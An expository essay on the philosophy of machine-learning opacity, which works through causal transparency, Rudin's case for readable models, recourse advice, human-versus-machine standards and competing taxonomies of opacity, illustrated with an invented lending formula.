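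P(default | do(landline)) = 0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.28

Taking away everybody's landline would also give 0.28. The lender observes a difference of ten percentage points between the groups, but changing who has a landline would have no effect.

Nobody could discover this from the formula, or from records that contain only missed payments, landlines and defaults. Suppose instead that landlines do prevent defaults, because the lender phones its customers before each instalment is due. The applicant's new landline would then cut the real risk to 0.27. But the records could be exactly the same, and training on them would produce the same three numbers. Since the model is identical in the two cases, nobody could tell which case they are in, even from a complete explanation of its outputs.

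### Causally transparent but not causally reliable

De Felice and colleagues distinguish causal transparency from causal reliability, and a model can have one without the other. A model is causally transparent to a user who can understand the causal structure of its decision-making. It is causally reliable if that structure is consistent with the causes at work in what it predicts.

Their example is a model that classifies a picture of a coloured digit as odd or even. It first identifies the number and the colour, then uses both to classify the digit. Anyone can follow this, so the model is causally transparent. But a digit's colour has nothing to do with whether it is even, so the model isn't causally reliable. The lender's formula is also causally transparent but not causally reliable if landlines have no effect on repayment.

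The digit model is a concept bottleneck model. One part of such a network turns the raw input into concepts that people have words for, and another part predicts from those concepts. In the usual design, every concept feeds directly into the prediction. De Felice and colleagues point out that this can mislead people. If a model bases a diagnosis of lung cancer on both smoking and coughing, somebody might conclude that coughing less would lower the risk of cancer.

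Their own design arranges the concepts in a causal graph and predicts each concept from its direct causes. An algorithm first searches the data for a graph that fits. Data alone often leave the direction of an arrow undecided, so a language model then uses relevant documents to either give each undecided arrow a direction or delete it.

De Felice and colleagues tested this on six datasets whose true graphs they knew. One is about monitoring hospital patients, and its true graph has 46 arrows. The usual design got 78 arrows wrong, counting missing and extra ones. The search algorithm alone got 13 wrong, and adding the language model reduced this to 10. The new models were also about as accurate as an ordinary neural network. For example, they scored 80.5% against its 80.0% at detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and 58.1% against its 60.3% on a task with pictures of birds.

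They also tested the digit models with a misleading colour pattern. All the odd digits were green in the training pictures, and all the even digits were green in the test pictures. Every model failed, including the new one, because the part that processes the picture had learned to rely on colour. When the researchers supplied the correct number by hand, the new model improved the most, to about 90%, because the language model had deleted the arrow between colour and parity.

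Another test used an imaginary hiring decision in which an applicant's attractiveness affected whether they counted as qualified, and this affected whether they should get the job. Fixing the value of "qualified" should therefore remove the effect of attractiveness. In the new model, that effect fell to 0.0%. In three older designs, it was still between about 12% and 22%, because every concept in them has its own connection to the decision.

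These results are good evidence that engineers can build a model around a causal graph without losing much accuracy, but weaker evidence that such systems can discover the graph themselves. The language model helped most with a network of proteins that carry signals in cells, where it reduced the number of wrong arrows from 17 to 7. But for that dataset the researchers themselves supplied the documents, apparently including the paper that the network comes from. They acknowledge that their method needs a good base of existing knowledge, and that biases in that knowledge can make the resulting model less reliable.

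### Can a network explain what it predicts?

Nobody has drawn a causal graph for an ordinary neural network. Boge argues that such a network is an instrument that predicts without explaining. In a physicist's equation for a mass bouncing on a spring, one symbol stands for the mass's position and another reflects how strongly friction slows it down. Somebody who knows what the symbols mean can use the equation to think about springs. A network can predict successfully without anybody assigning its weights a meaning. People interpret only its inputs and outputs, and Boge thinks this leaves the network with too few concepts to help people understand an underlying mechanism.

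A model can be unrealistic without being an instrument in this sense. Schelling's board of coins leaves out almost everything about real cities, but its coins stand for households, so it can offer at least a possible explanation of segregation.

Boge's class of instruments also includes some very simple formulas. One is Rydberg's formula for the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen gives off:

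1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here R is a constant and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers. If they are 2 and 3, the wavelength is about 656 nanometres, which is hydrogen's red line. The formula is short and accurate, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen has these lines. Niels Bohr's model of the atom gave physicists their first explanation. Boge also includes statistical models that have no theory behind them, because their parameters describe the data and not what produced it. The lender's formula is one of these.

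Boge accepts that a network can contribute to understanding. Scientists have to interpret its inputs and outputs beforehand, establish what the trained network represents, and connect this to a mechanism using other knowledge. He worries about fields where they don't have that knowledge. For example, a network that sorts unlabelled particle collisions into groups might produce a group that no theory predicts, and physicists might lack the concepts to work out what its collisions have in common.

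Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, leaves open the possibility that a network contains an explanation. Suppose that a scientist trains a network to forecast the weather, without putting much knowledge of the weather into it, and the network predicts a thunderstorm. Does the scientist now understand why there will be a thunderstorm? Drawing on several philosophical theories of understanding, Beisbart sets out five conditions:

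- There is an explanation. It is an argument that leads to the thunderstorm, and it includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism and nothing irrelevant.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- The scientist accepts it.
- The scientist can use it, for instance to infer what would have happened if the conditions had been slightly different.
- The scientist has good reason to accept it.

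One can write the network's prediction as an argument: the temperature, pressure and so on have certain values now; later weather depends on these values in the way that the network's function describes; therefore there will be a thunderstorm. This argument is an explanation only if the premise about the function breaks down into laws, causes or mechanisms. The premise may instead just summarise correlations, and a scientist who has only trained and run the network can't tell which it does. The scientist could have some reason to think that the network contains the right explanation, but still couldn't state it or reason with it. Beisbart compares this to a person who trusts that Berta knows where the party is, but doesn't know where it is themselves.

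This doubt doesn't arise for a conventional weather simulation, because its programmers put the laws of fluid motion into it. Researchers sometimes find a law in a neural network. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and showed that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation, but they had built it around forces between pairs of bodies and assumed two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out". The phrase also fits the causal graphs of De Felice and colleagues to some extent, since the language model drew on what scientists had already written about causes.

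Beisbart thinks opacity is the main reason people can't tell whether a network contains an explanation. If nobody knows what the network does with temperature and pressure, nobody can ask whether the atmosphere works the same way. That is true of networks, but people can be unable to tell even when there is no opacity in Vaassen's sense. The lender's staff know exactly what their formula does with a landline, but they still can't tell whether the −0.10 is the effect of having a telephone or a by-product of housing.

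### Using networks to look for causes

Some philosophers think this pessimism comes from looking at the network in isolation. In a talk at the Philosophy of Science Association's conference, PSA (2022), Eamon Duede argued that deep learning is only one part of a wider process of discovery, in which an opaque network can lead scientists to breakthroughs they can justify. For example, a chemist might use a network's unexplained prediction to decide which compound to test. The chemist can then use the test to justify a belief about the compound, without relying on the network. Beisbart doesn't dispute that networks are useful in this way. The five conditions are about what a scientist needs in order to understand a phenomenon, wherever the idea for the explanation came from.

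A more ambitious view is that scientists can find causes by running a model several times with different inputs. Beisbart discusses a study by Knüsel and Baumberger, who used a model trained on monthly changes in global temperature and on the influences that heat or cool the atmosphere. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences. Under John Stuart Mill's method of difference, if two cases differ in only one respect and have different results, that respect is at least part of the cause. By this reasoning, human activity is a partial cause of global warming.

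The lender could reason in the same way and go wrong. If its staff run the formula on the refused applicant with and without a landline, the scores differ by 0.10, and they might conclude that having no landline is a partial cause of default. Beisbart explains that Mill's method requires homogeneity, meaning that a change in the chosen input must not go along with a change in some other cause. The lender's records violate this requirement, because people with landlines also tend to have stable housing. Researchers can rule out such a problem only if they already know a good deal about the causes. Climate scientists have that knowledge about what warms the planet, but the lender may never have thought about housing.

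Buijsman is optimistic about models built specifically to find causes. The lender could use one technique, double machine learning, if it had recorded its customers' housing. The staff would train one model to predict from housing who has a landline, and another to predict from housing who defaults. On the invented figures, the first would give a probability of about 95% for people in stable housing and 60% for everybody else, and the second would give 25% and 45%. The staff would then subtract these predictions from what actually happened, and check whether people who had landlines more often than their housing predicts also defaulted less often than it predicts. In this example they didn't, so the estimated effect of a landline is zero, not −0.10.

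The staff would have to decide beforehand that housing belongs in the calculation and which way the arrows run. Algorithms can infer the arrows from data, but they make mistakes. Buijsman reports that one algorithm from 2018 found a certain true arrow in 54 out of 100 runs and pointed it the wrong way in 35. With a suitable graph, however, the technique can produce real explanations. Researchers used it to study why chemical dispersants make oil spills break down faster. They found that dispersants make certain cells more abundant and productive, and that these cells speed up the breakdown.

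Buijsman is more cautious about ordinary predictive networks, even when researchers can explain their outputs. In one study, researchers looked for simple causal diagrams inside Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it judged whether a price fell between two limits. They found diagrams that matched its behaviour in 85% of the test cases, which is good progress towards a causal explanation of Alpaca's outputs. But a diagram extracted in the same way from the pneumonia model would still show asthma lowering the risk of death, which is accurate about the model but not the disease. Buijsman would treat the diagram as a candidate explanation that scientists would have to test by intervening.

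### Is missing causal knowledge a kind of opacity?

The lender's formula is about as readable as a model can be, but like any plain regression on such records, it doesn't show what causes people to default. If that made a model opaque, a sum of three numbers would be opaque even to people who know everything about it. A barometer has the same limitation. A storm is likely when the needle falls, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent it. Few people would call the barometer opaque for that reason, and seeing all its parts wouldn't help them prevent a storm.

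Some philosophers do use "opacity" in a related way. Sullivan writes of an external opacity problem, which concerns checking a model against the world, and Facchini and Termine describe link opacity, which covers missing information about causes. One reason to use the word this way is that if a scientist studies a disease with a model and learns nothing about its causes, it makes little difference to the scientist whether the model was unreadable or contained no information about causes.

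But this usage has the odd consequence that a formula can become less opaque without changing and without anyone learning more about how it works. Suppose the lender approves 1,000 applicants it would normally refuse and installs landlines for 500 of them, chosen at random. If about 185 people in each group default, landlines make no difference. If only about 135 of the people with new landlines default, landlines help. Either way, the lender now knows whether landlines reduce defaults. If missing causal knowledge had made its formula opaque, the formula would now be less opaque.

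It is clearer to say that the lender lacks causal knowledge of the world, and to keep "opaque" for cases where people lack knowledge of the model. The lender could run the same experiment with a network nobody can read, because the experiment depends only on who gets a telephone and who repays. Knowledge of the model is still useful, because seeing the landline term in the formula would give the lender's staff the idea of testing telephones.

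## Arguments that fail when the word changes meaning

A feather is light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Both premises sound true, but "light" is about weight in one and colour in the other, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Logicians call this mistake equivocation. Arguments about machine learning can go wrong in the same way, because people call a model opaque when it is too big to read, when its owner keeps it secret, and when nobody knows whether its predictions will hold. The mistake is harder to spot here because the conclusions are usually plausible and some are true for other reasons.

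### Too complex to trust

Here is a common complaint about neural networks, written out in steps:

1. Nobody can follow how a large network computes its outputs, so it is opaque.
2. People can't trust the outputs of an opaque system.
3. So people can't trust the outputs of a large network.

The first premise is about size. The second is plausible only if "opaque" means that people have no good evidence that the outputs are right. The addition network is a counterexample, since anyone could have checked all its answers before researchers worked out how it computed them.

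Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, comes close to making this argument. She imagines an analyst who explains a black box with a simpler model that agrees with it 90% of the time. A tenth of the explanations are then wrong, so nobody can trust the explanations, and therefore, she writes, nobody can trust the black box either. The last step doesn't follow. Suppose a network reads 990 of 1,000 scans correctly, and the simpler model disagrees with it on 100 of the 1,000. The simpler model is then a poor account of the network, but the network's 990 correct readings are still correct.

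"Trust" can change meaning as well. Lipton remarks that if it only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. But people may also care which cases a model gets right. Suppose a doctor and a network each misread 10 scans out of 100. The hospital makes no more errors by handing the work to the network if both misread the same 10. If they misread different ones, a doctor who knew when to overrule the network could get all 100 right. People can also distrust a model they know to be accurate. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to guide where police send officers. It may predict well without correcting for racial bias in its training data, or for the effect of its own predictions in keeping some neighbourhoods over-policed.

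A more modest argument works. If nobody can read a model, nobody can find its faults by reading it, so people need other evidence before they rely on it, such as tests on the kind of case it will be used on. (Durán's computational reliabilism is one theory of what that evidence could be.) Where they can't run such tests, complexity leaves them with less reason to believe the outputs. How much less depends on the case, so the argument doesn't justify rejecting all large networks.

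### Public weights and private confusion

An argument can fail because "transparent" means "not secret" in one premise and "understandable" in the next. For example, one could argue that a system is transparent if its code and parameters are public, that people can understand and contest the decisions of a transparent system, and that people can therefore understand and contest the decisions of any company that publishes its code and parameters. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a refused applicant who received a link to the system's 2.8 trillion weights still couldn't tell from them why the application was refused.

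Anyone who expects disclosure alone to make companies answerable is assuming something like this argument, though few would state it so baldly. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several objections to full disclosure. Some are about the harm it could do, for instance that people might game the system or that companies might lose their competitive edge. Another is that disclosure may make companies only slightly more answerable, because sophisticated algorithms "usually are inherently opaque".

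The phrase "black box" makes the confusion more likely. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies it to any model that is either too complicated for a human to understand or proprietary. Rudin also uses it for both, but explains in an appendix why the difference matters. People at least know which variables a complicated public model uses and what form it takes, but they may not even be able to run a simple proprietary model to see how it responds.

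COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, seems simple but secret. According to Rudin, experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if Northpointe published it. Rudin points out that secrecy can also give a model's owner a reason to make it more complex, because outsiders may easily reverse-engineer a model with only a few terms.

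Publishing a model is still quite useful. Cammarata audited the neurons of an open language model, which outsiders can't do when a company keeps its weights private. A university can run a published model on its own test cases, and a journalist can check whether it takes an applicant's postcode as an input. Defenders of disclosure can say that it lets people with the skill and hardware inspect a system, but they can't promise that the applicant will understand the refusal.

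### Rudin's case for readable models

Switching courts and hospitals to simple models, as some people recommend, would not remove the kind of opacity that comes from unreliable patterns. The crude argument for switching is that opacity makes algorithms dangerous, simple models aren't opaque, and so simple models remove the danger. But the pneumonia model with the asthma rule was readable and still relied on an unreliable pattern, so doctors who followed the model could have killed people.

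Rudin is the best-known advocate of readable models, and her argument is much better than this one:

1. When the stakes are high, people need to know what a model actually computes, so that they can find its mistakes and combine its output with what else they know.
2. A post hoc explanation can't guarantee this knowledge, because it may not be faithful to the model.
3. A readable model is its own explanation, so it is faithful automatically.
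4. For most high-stakes decisions, a readable model can be as accurate as a black box.
5. So people should use readable models for these decisions.

Rudin illustrates the problem of faithfulness with ProPublica's study of COMPAS. By her account, the journalists fitted a linear model to the scores, included race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. This leaves open ProPublica's separate claim about the errors of COMPAS. In another of her examples, a map of the regions of a husky photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as a map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the image the network used, but did not explain why it labelled the image a husky rather than a flute.

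A readable model also makes it easier for people to notice what is missing. Rudin says that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it separately, and that many of them may not know this. They would see the omission in a short list of rules. A short list also leaves less room for data entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each fact, the chance of at least one error in a file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for a model that uses three facts.

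Rudin backs up the premise about accuracy with a model of about that size. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin reports that readable models also did just as well as black boxes in a 2018 competition that the credit-scoring company FICO held for black boxes with explanations.

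Rudin thinks these results have a general cause. When models are fitted to a finite set of records, many of them are often almost equally accurate but make different predictions. She calls these models a Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. This is plausible for tables of facts about people, although Rudin offers it as a theory, not a proof. It is little help with language, where nobody has a readable model that performs as well as a large network. OpenAI's sparse language models were easier to understand than ordinary ones, but less capable.

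The first three premises all use "opacity" to mean not knowing what the model computes, so the argument doesn't equivocate. It succeeds wherever the fourth premise is true, but it establishes less than some readers may think. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, and we can't tell from the list of three rules whether it predicts crime or policing. Rudin notes that such models are predictive, not causal.

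She also goes too far in discussing a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia but had picked up on the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which identified the type of machine. She writes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, but the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s missed some misleading patterns in models they could read. People can also misread such models. Lipton points out that the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age. If frail people are more likely to get vaccinated, a model that leaves out frailty may make the vaccine look harmful.

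Rudin considers banning black boxes from certain high-stakes uses whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. This fits her argument well, because the fourth premise is true of some tasks and false of others, and the reports would help show which.

### Advice drawn from an explanation

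An applicant who learns why the lender refused the loan naturally wants to do something about it, and may reason like this:

1. The explanation correctly identifies the inputs that led to the refusal.
2. If those inputs had been different, the lender would have granted the loan.
3. So I should change those inputs.

The second step is true of the current model. The third also depends on what the change would cost, how it would affect the applicant's finances, and whether the lender will still be using the same model afterwards. The applicant is treating a causal explanation of the model's output as causal knowledge of the world.

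How hard a change is varies from person to person, and that alone can make the advice useless. Rudin imagines a lender who could truthfully tell an applicant that they would have qualified with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings, or that they would have qualified with a job that paid $500 more a week. Which is easier depends on the applicant's life, and the lender doesn't know enough about it to choose.

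The lender may also choose badly on purpose. Suppose its network refuses a man of 64 who would have got the loan if he had been ten years younger, or if he had owed $5,000 less. A letter that mentions only the debt gives him something he can act on, but hides that his age counted against him, which he might have wanted to challenge. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn that the trend towards feasible and actionable explanations has ethical costs and can lead to explanation hacking. They argue that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding instead. For this man, that would mean being told about his age even though he can't change it.

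Even affordable and honest advice can improve a score without improving anything else, as the landline did. In a real example from Lipton, people can raise their credit rating by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This lowers their debt ratio but makes them no better able to repay.

If enough people take this sort of advice, it stops working. Of the lender's past borrowers with one missed payment, 9,000 had landlines, and 2,430 of those (27%) defaulted. Suppose that refused applicants now install landlines, get loans and default at their old rate of 37%. Once about 3,900 of them have borrowed, the lender has 12,900 borrowers with landlines and roughly 3,870 defaults, just over 30%. When it retrains its formula on these records, it will refuse everybody with one missed payment, including new applicants who paid for a landline to follow the advice.

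König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study this effect. (Recourse means action a person can take to reverse a decision.) They compare methods that give different kinds of advice. An ordinary counterfactual explanation looks for the cheapest change that makes the model say yes. Improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action *a* that satisfies

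P(qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t

A person with features x must have a probability of at least t of being qualified after taking the action. For a software job, the ordinary method might recommend that a rejected candidate post more code on GitHub, which some people do with automated programs. The improvement-focused method might recommend a master's degree.

König and colleagues tested the methods on data about college students, using a model that predicted first-year grades. They set up the test so that a by-product of good grades was easier to change than a cause of them, and the ordinary method recommended changing the by-product. When they retrained the model on data that included people who had followed this advice, it accepted nearly 80% fewer of those people than the original model had. Improvement-focused advice stayed as good as before, both in this test and in the artificial settings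 they tried.

They also prove that advice about causes can fail. In one example, an employer accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. Candidates have a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Graduates are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and non-graduates if theirs is above 0.55. All graduates are active on GitHub, but only qualified non-graduates are. The employer therefore accepts graduates, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects non-graduates with no GitHub activity, whose autonomy is at most 0.55.

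Suppose these people now get degrees. Only those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, about 18% of them (0.10/0.55). If the new graduates make up a fifth of the employer's new data, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects every graduate. The degree helped some of them, but their earlier rejection was already evidence about them.

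König and colleagues recommend that organisations give only advice that can improve a person's actual qualifications. An explanation supports such advice when the input it identifies is also a cause of the outcome and the person can change it. To know whether both conditions hold, a lender needs evidence about borrowers as well as a faithful account of its model.

### The doctor who looked at eyebrows

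Some philosophers find all these demands on machines unfair. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to "an unrealistically high standard", perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, summarises their reasoning in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

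Søgaard illustrates the first premise with a doctor called Mary, who has seen many patients with sleep apnoea, all of whom happened to have bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, comes to her about his shallow breathing at night. She diagnoses sleep apnoea, but he noticed her staring at his eyebrows and complains to the National Board of Health. The board would struggle to find out whether his eyebrows influenced her. She may not know herself, since people's reports about their own reasons are often unreliable, and she may not even remember the earlier patients. With a neural network, the board could print out every calculation, even though there would be far too many to read. Søgaard therefore concludes that, in practice, networks are less opaque than people.

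He is right if the question is whether anyone can inspect the mechanism, but people who ask for transparency often want something else. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) asks whether a linear model is interpretable. It is interpretable in the sense that it is simple. With a post hoc method, it might also be able to explain itself in words. It certainly can't explain which workings of the world its predictions depend on. Lipton says the answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker. Mary's brain is hopelessly complicated, but she can tell Eric how sleep apnoea obstructs breathing, what test would confirm it and what result would change her mind. A network may have a printable mechanism and still be unable to do any of this, so the comparison in the first premise depends on which ability is meant.

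Hill grants the first premise and rejects the second. He argues that people evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are stable, similar from person to person, and relatively safe. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so their hidden processes could produce decisions that no human would make. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. He worries, less dramatically, that AI will invent new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them, while human prejudice stays predictable.

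Mary's bias came from her own unusual run of patients, which shows that human processes are not as uniform as Hill suggests. It also means that Eric can get a second opinion from a doctor who doesn't share her bias. If a thousand hospitals use the same network, however, a second copy will have the same bias as the first. Hill's own reply shifts the subject slightly from transparency to reliability. Strange and dangerous decisions are a problem of reliability, and they justify a demand for more transparency only if looking inside the system would help people catch them, and sometimes extensive testing would help more.

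Machines are also much easier to test than people. Testers can run a network twice on the same patient's file, changing only one detail, and then repeat this with 10,000 other files. They can't do this with a doctor, who would remember the first file. A doctor also has a claim to privacy that a network lacks. So it isn't unfair to ask more of a machine when it can easily provide it.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research into why people expect more transparency from algorithms than from other people. The researchers conclude that holding inscrutable algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate humans may harm society. The magazine replies that this conclusion depends on the algorithms really being more accurate, and that somebody has to provide clear evidence of this in fields such as hiring, healthcare and punishment.

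Justifications should indeed meet the same standard whether or not a decision involved AI. A post on the legal website Verfassungsblog argues that public agencies should explain decisions made with AI exactly as they explain others. The agency stays responsible, and citizens can question it in ordinary language about its rationale, even if the calculation isn't mathematically transparent. Someone who loses a benefit is entitled to a justification whether a person or a machine did the calculation. Zerilli and colleagues' argument is therefore sound for justifications, but it wouldn't excuse a company from letting inspectors test its network.

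### Does the vagueness harm research?

All five arguments are about how people use models. Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers weren't careful with the words either. He found that papers on interpretability gave various and sometimes non-overlapping reasons for wanting it. These included trusting a model, discovering causes, making sure the model works in unfamiliar conditions, giving a human decision-maker useful information, and checking that decisions are fair. Yet many papers declared a model interpretable without defining the term, and he wrote that such claims may have a "quasi-scientific character".

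A year later Lipton added that researchers were blaming the opacity of neural networks for problems that all supervised learning shares. A linear model also can't distinguish essential correlations from spurious ones, and it doesn't account for fairness. Researchers who make this mistake may spend years making networks more readable without solving the original problem. Lipton also noticed that researchers sometimes offered only an attractive picture as proof that a model was interpretable.

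Arguments about AI still shift between meanings of "opacity". *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies how countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence from the opacity of AI. One passage attributes that opacity to the complexity of the models. It starts with the number of parameters and the causes of particular outputs, then discusses the random sampling that makes outputs vary, the classifier that mistook huskies for wolves because of snow, and post hoc explanations that rationalise. It ends with COMPAS as a case where interpretability features make an opaque system look legitimate, although COMPAS is hard to understand mainly because it is secret.

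This matters because Tran concludes that opacity is a lasting feature of AI and that governments should rely on audits and certificates instead. Some of the problems in the passage can be fixed. Engineers can usually reproduce a random output by setting the same random seed, developers can retrain the husky classifier on pictures without snow, and a legislature could make Northpointe publish its weights. Tran's separate discussion of secrecy, in the next passage, supports the conclusion better. Rival governments can't verify each other's AI systems largely because they won't show them to each other, and countries that both sides trust could benefit from this secrecy even if researchers learn to interpret neural networks.

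Vague terms also make it hard to interpret disagreements between explanation methods. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou observe that different post hoc methods can yield different explanations, and Tran cites evidence that they can contradict each other about the same output. Methods can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong. Suppose the lender starts every applicant at 0.27 and adds 0.10 once for a missed payment, a recent change of job, or both. An applicant with both gets 0.37, and how much each fact contributed depends on what "contributed" means.

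| Method | Missed payment | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one fact from this applicant's file | 0 | 0 |
| Add one fact to a clean file | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Add both facts to a clean file, and average over the two possible orders | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last row contains Shapley values, which the popular method SHAP estimates. All three rows are correct, but they differ because "contribute" can mean what would happen if the fact disappeared, what it could do by itself, or its fair share of the total. The applicant needs the first row, which shows that fixing only one of the two problems would achieve nothing. Someone who read the Shapley values as advice might pay off the missed payment and expect to score 0.32.

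Some disagreements between explanations are real failures. LIME chooses its altered copies of the input at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction. A method can also be unfaithful to the model. But researchers can't count these failures until they have said what each method is supposed to measure.

Working researchers reply that they get on well enough without a shared definition. Wetzel and colleagues answer Lipton, and a similar critique by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, by pointing out that people do interpret even deep networks in various respects. They sort these interpretations by, for example, whether each one covers a single input or the whole model, and whether it checks an idea that researchers already had or discovers a new one. Rudin similarly points out that computer scientists measure accuracy in many ways, choosing a measure to suit the task,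 and nobody demands a single definition.

The best work supports the reply that a field can make progress with a vague name for its subject as long as its individual claims are precise. Nanda and colleagues made a specific claim about how their network added numbers and tested it, without having to define interpretability. Similarly, researchers can measure how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint without a theory of transparency.

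AUC has an exact definition, so anyone can show that Durán misread the figure for the network that was supposed to recognise criminals. If the network's designers had instead reported that it was highly interpretable, readers could have understood that in half a dozen ways, and nobody could have shown that any of them was mistaken, because "interpretable" has no exact definition.

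## Whether to split the word, keep it or drop it

One way to prevent these mistakes is to replace "opacity" with several narrower terms. Researchers, including Burrell, have been proposing such terms since at least 2016, and there are now so many sets of them that readers need help telling the sets apart. A recent paper, *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025), sorts cases by who lacks the knowledge and whether they could ever get it.

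The table compares eight classifications. Its last column uses one word for each of the refused applicant's questions: size (is the model too big to follow?), reason (why did I get this result?), design (who made it this way, and is somebody hiding it?), pattern (does it still hold?) and cause (would a landline make me less likely to default?). A question counts as covered only if the classification has a category for it. For example, Søgaard found that size makes models hard to understand, but size isn't one of his two kinds of opacity.

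| Classification | Categories | What it sorts | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Secrecy, technical illiteracy, mismatch with human reasoning | Causes | Size, reason, design |
| Creel | Functional, structural, run | Objects: the algorithm, its code, one run | Reason |
| Boge | How-opacity, what-opacity | Missing knowledge | Reason, design (training only) |
| Sullivan | Internal, external | Missing knowledge | Reason, pattern, cause |
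| Søgaard | Inference-opacity, training-opacity | Missing knowledge | Reason, design (training only) |
| Facchini and Termine | Access, semantic, link | Missing knowledge | Reason, design (secrecy only), cause |
| Mann and colleagues | Eight sources: architectural, analytical, socio-technical | Causes | Size, reason, design |
| Müller | Shallow, standard, deep | Persons | Reason, design (secrecy only) |

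No row covers all five questions. Sullivan's categories and those of Mann and colleagues would together cover them, but adding up categories from different rows wouldn't give the number of kinds of opacity, because the categories overlap. For example, a lender's secret neural network is a case of Burrell's secrecy, Søgaard's inference-opacity and Müller's standard opacity.

### Terms that look like synonyms

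Doboszewski and Elder call several of these distinctions "related but inequivalent". For instance, a model can have Søgaard's inference-opacity without Boge's what-opacity, although both sound like not knowing what goes on inside a model. The film-review classifier with a million parameters is inference-opaque, but it lacks what-opacity because its designers chose word counts as its features and it found none of its own.

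How-opacity and training-opacity also differ. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reduced how-opacity a little when they found that their networks learned in two phases. This finding doesn't explain why a particular weight in a particular network ended up at 0.0312, which is the kind of question training-opacity is about.

The terms with "link" in them are the most confusing. Sullivan uses "link uncertainty" for missing evidence, and Facchini and Termine use "link opacity" for missing content, but Mann and colleagues treat the two as one. Fleisher uses "link uncertainty" for not knowing which features of the world a model's parts track. The lender's formula has link uncertainty in Sullivan's sense, since nobody has checked whether landlines still predict anything, but not in Fleisher's, since anyone can see which term stands for the landline.

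Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, equates Creel's distinction between knowing an algorithm and knowing a run with computer scientists' distinction between global and local explanations. The two match only roughly. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit and caused a wrong diagnosis, a local explanation would list the inputs that mattered but leave out the cosmic ray, which Creel's run transparency would include. The "deep" in Müller's "deep opacity" does not refer to deep neural networks, and a spreadsheet can be deeply opaque in his sense.

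### Choosing the remedy by the source

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The company that makes it keeps the weights secret. Its engineers can't say which features of an X-ray the network relies on, and nobody has tested it on this hospital's patients. At a purchasing committee meeting, a doctor says, "This system is opaque." Everyone agrees, but some may mean that the weights are secret, others that nobody can say which features the network uses, and others that it hasn't been tested on the hospital's patients.

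Mann and colleagues would want the doctor to say where the opacity comes from, because different sources need different remedies. They divide their eight sources into three groups:

- **Architectural** sources are properties of the system. One is complexity, which engineers can reduce by building a simpler system or by giving people only the part of an explanation that they need. The other is foreign representation, where the system stores information in a form that people don't use.
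- **Analytical** sources are things that people lack: skills and background knowledge, tools, or resources such as time, money and computing power. The remedies include education, new software and cheaper methods of explanation.
- **Socio-technical** sources come from the way people organise their work. Experts depend on colleagues whose contributions they can't check, organisations lose knowledge, and some people conceal things on purpose. Documentation prevents losses, and laws, reverse engineering or whistle-blowers can end concealment. Dependence on other experts may be something people have to accept, in which case they need institutions they can trust.

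Foreign representation can require more than one remedy. If a network has learned something that matches a human concept, such as "tree", researchers can look for the match. If it responds to patterns that mean nothing to people, researchers may have to invent a new concept or settle for an approximation.

In these terms, the doctor would say, "The company is concealing the weights, and its own engineers can't translate what the network has learned into anything we would recognise." This is much more useful to the committee, which could make disclosure a condition of the contract, knowing that disclosure wouldn't solve the second problem.

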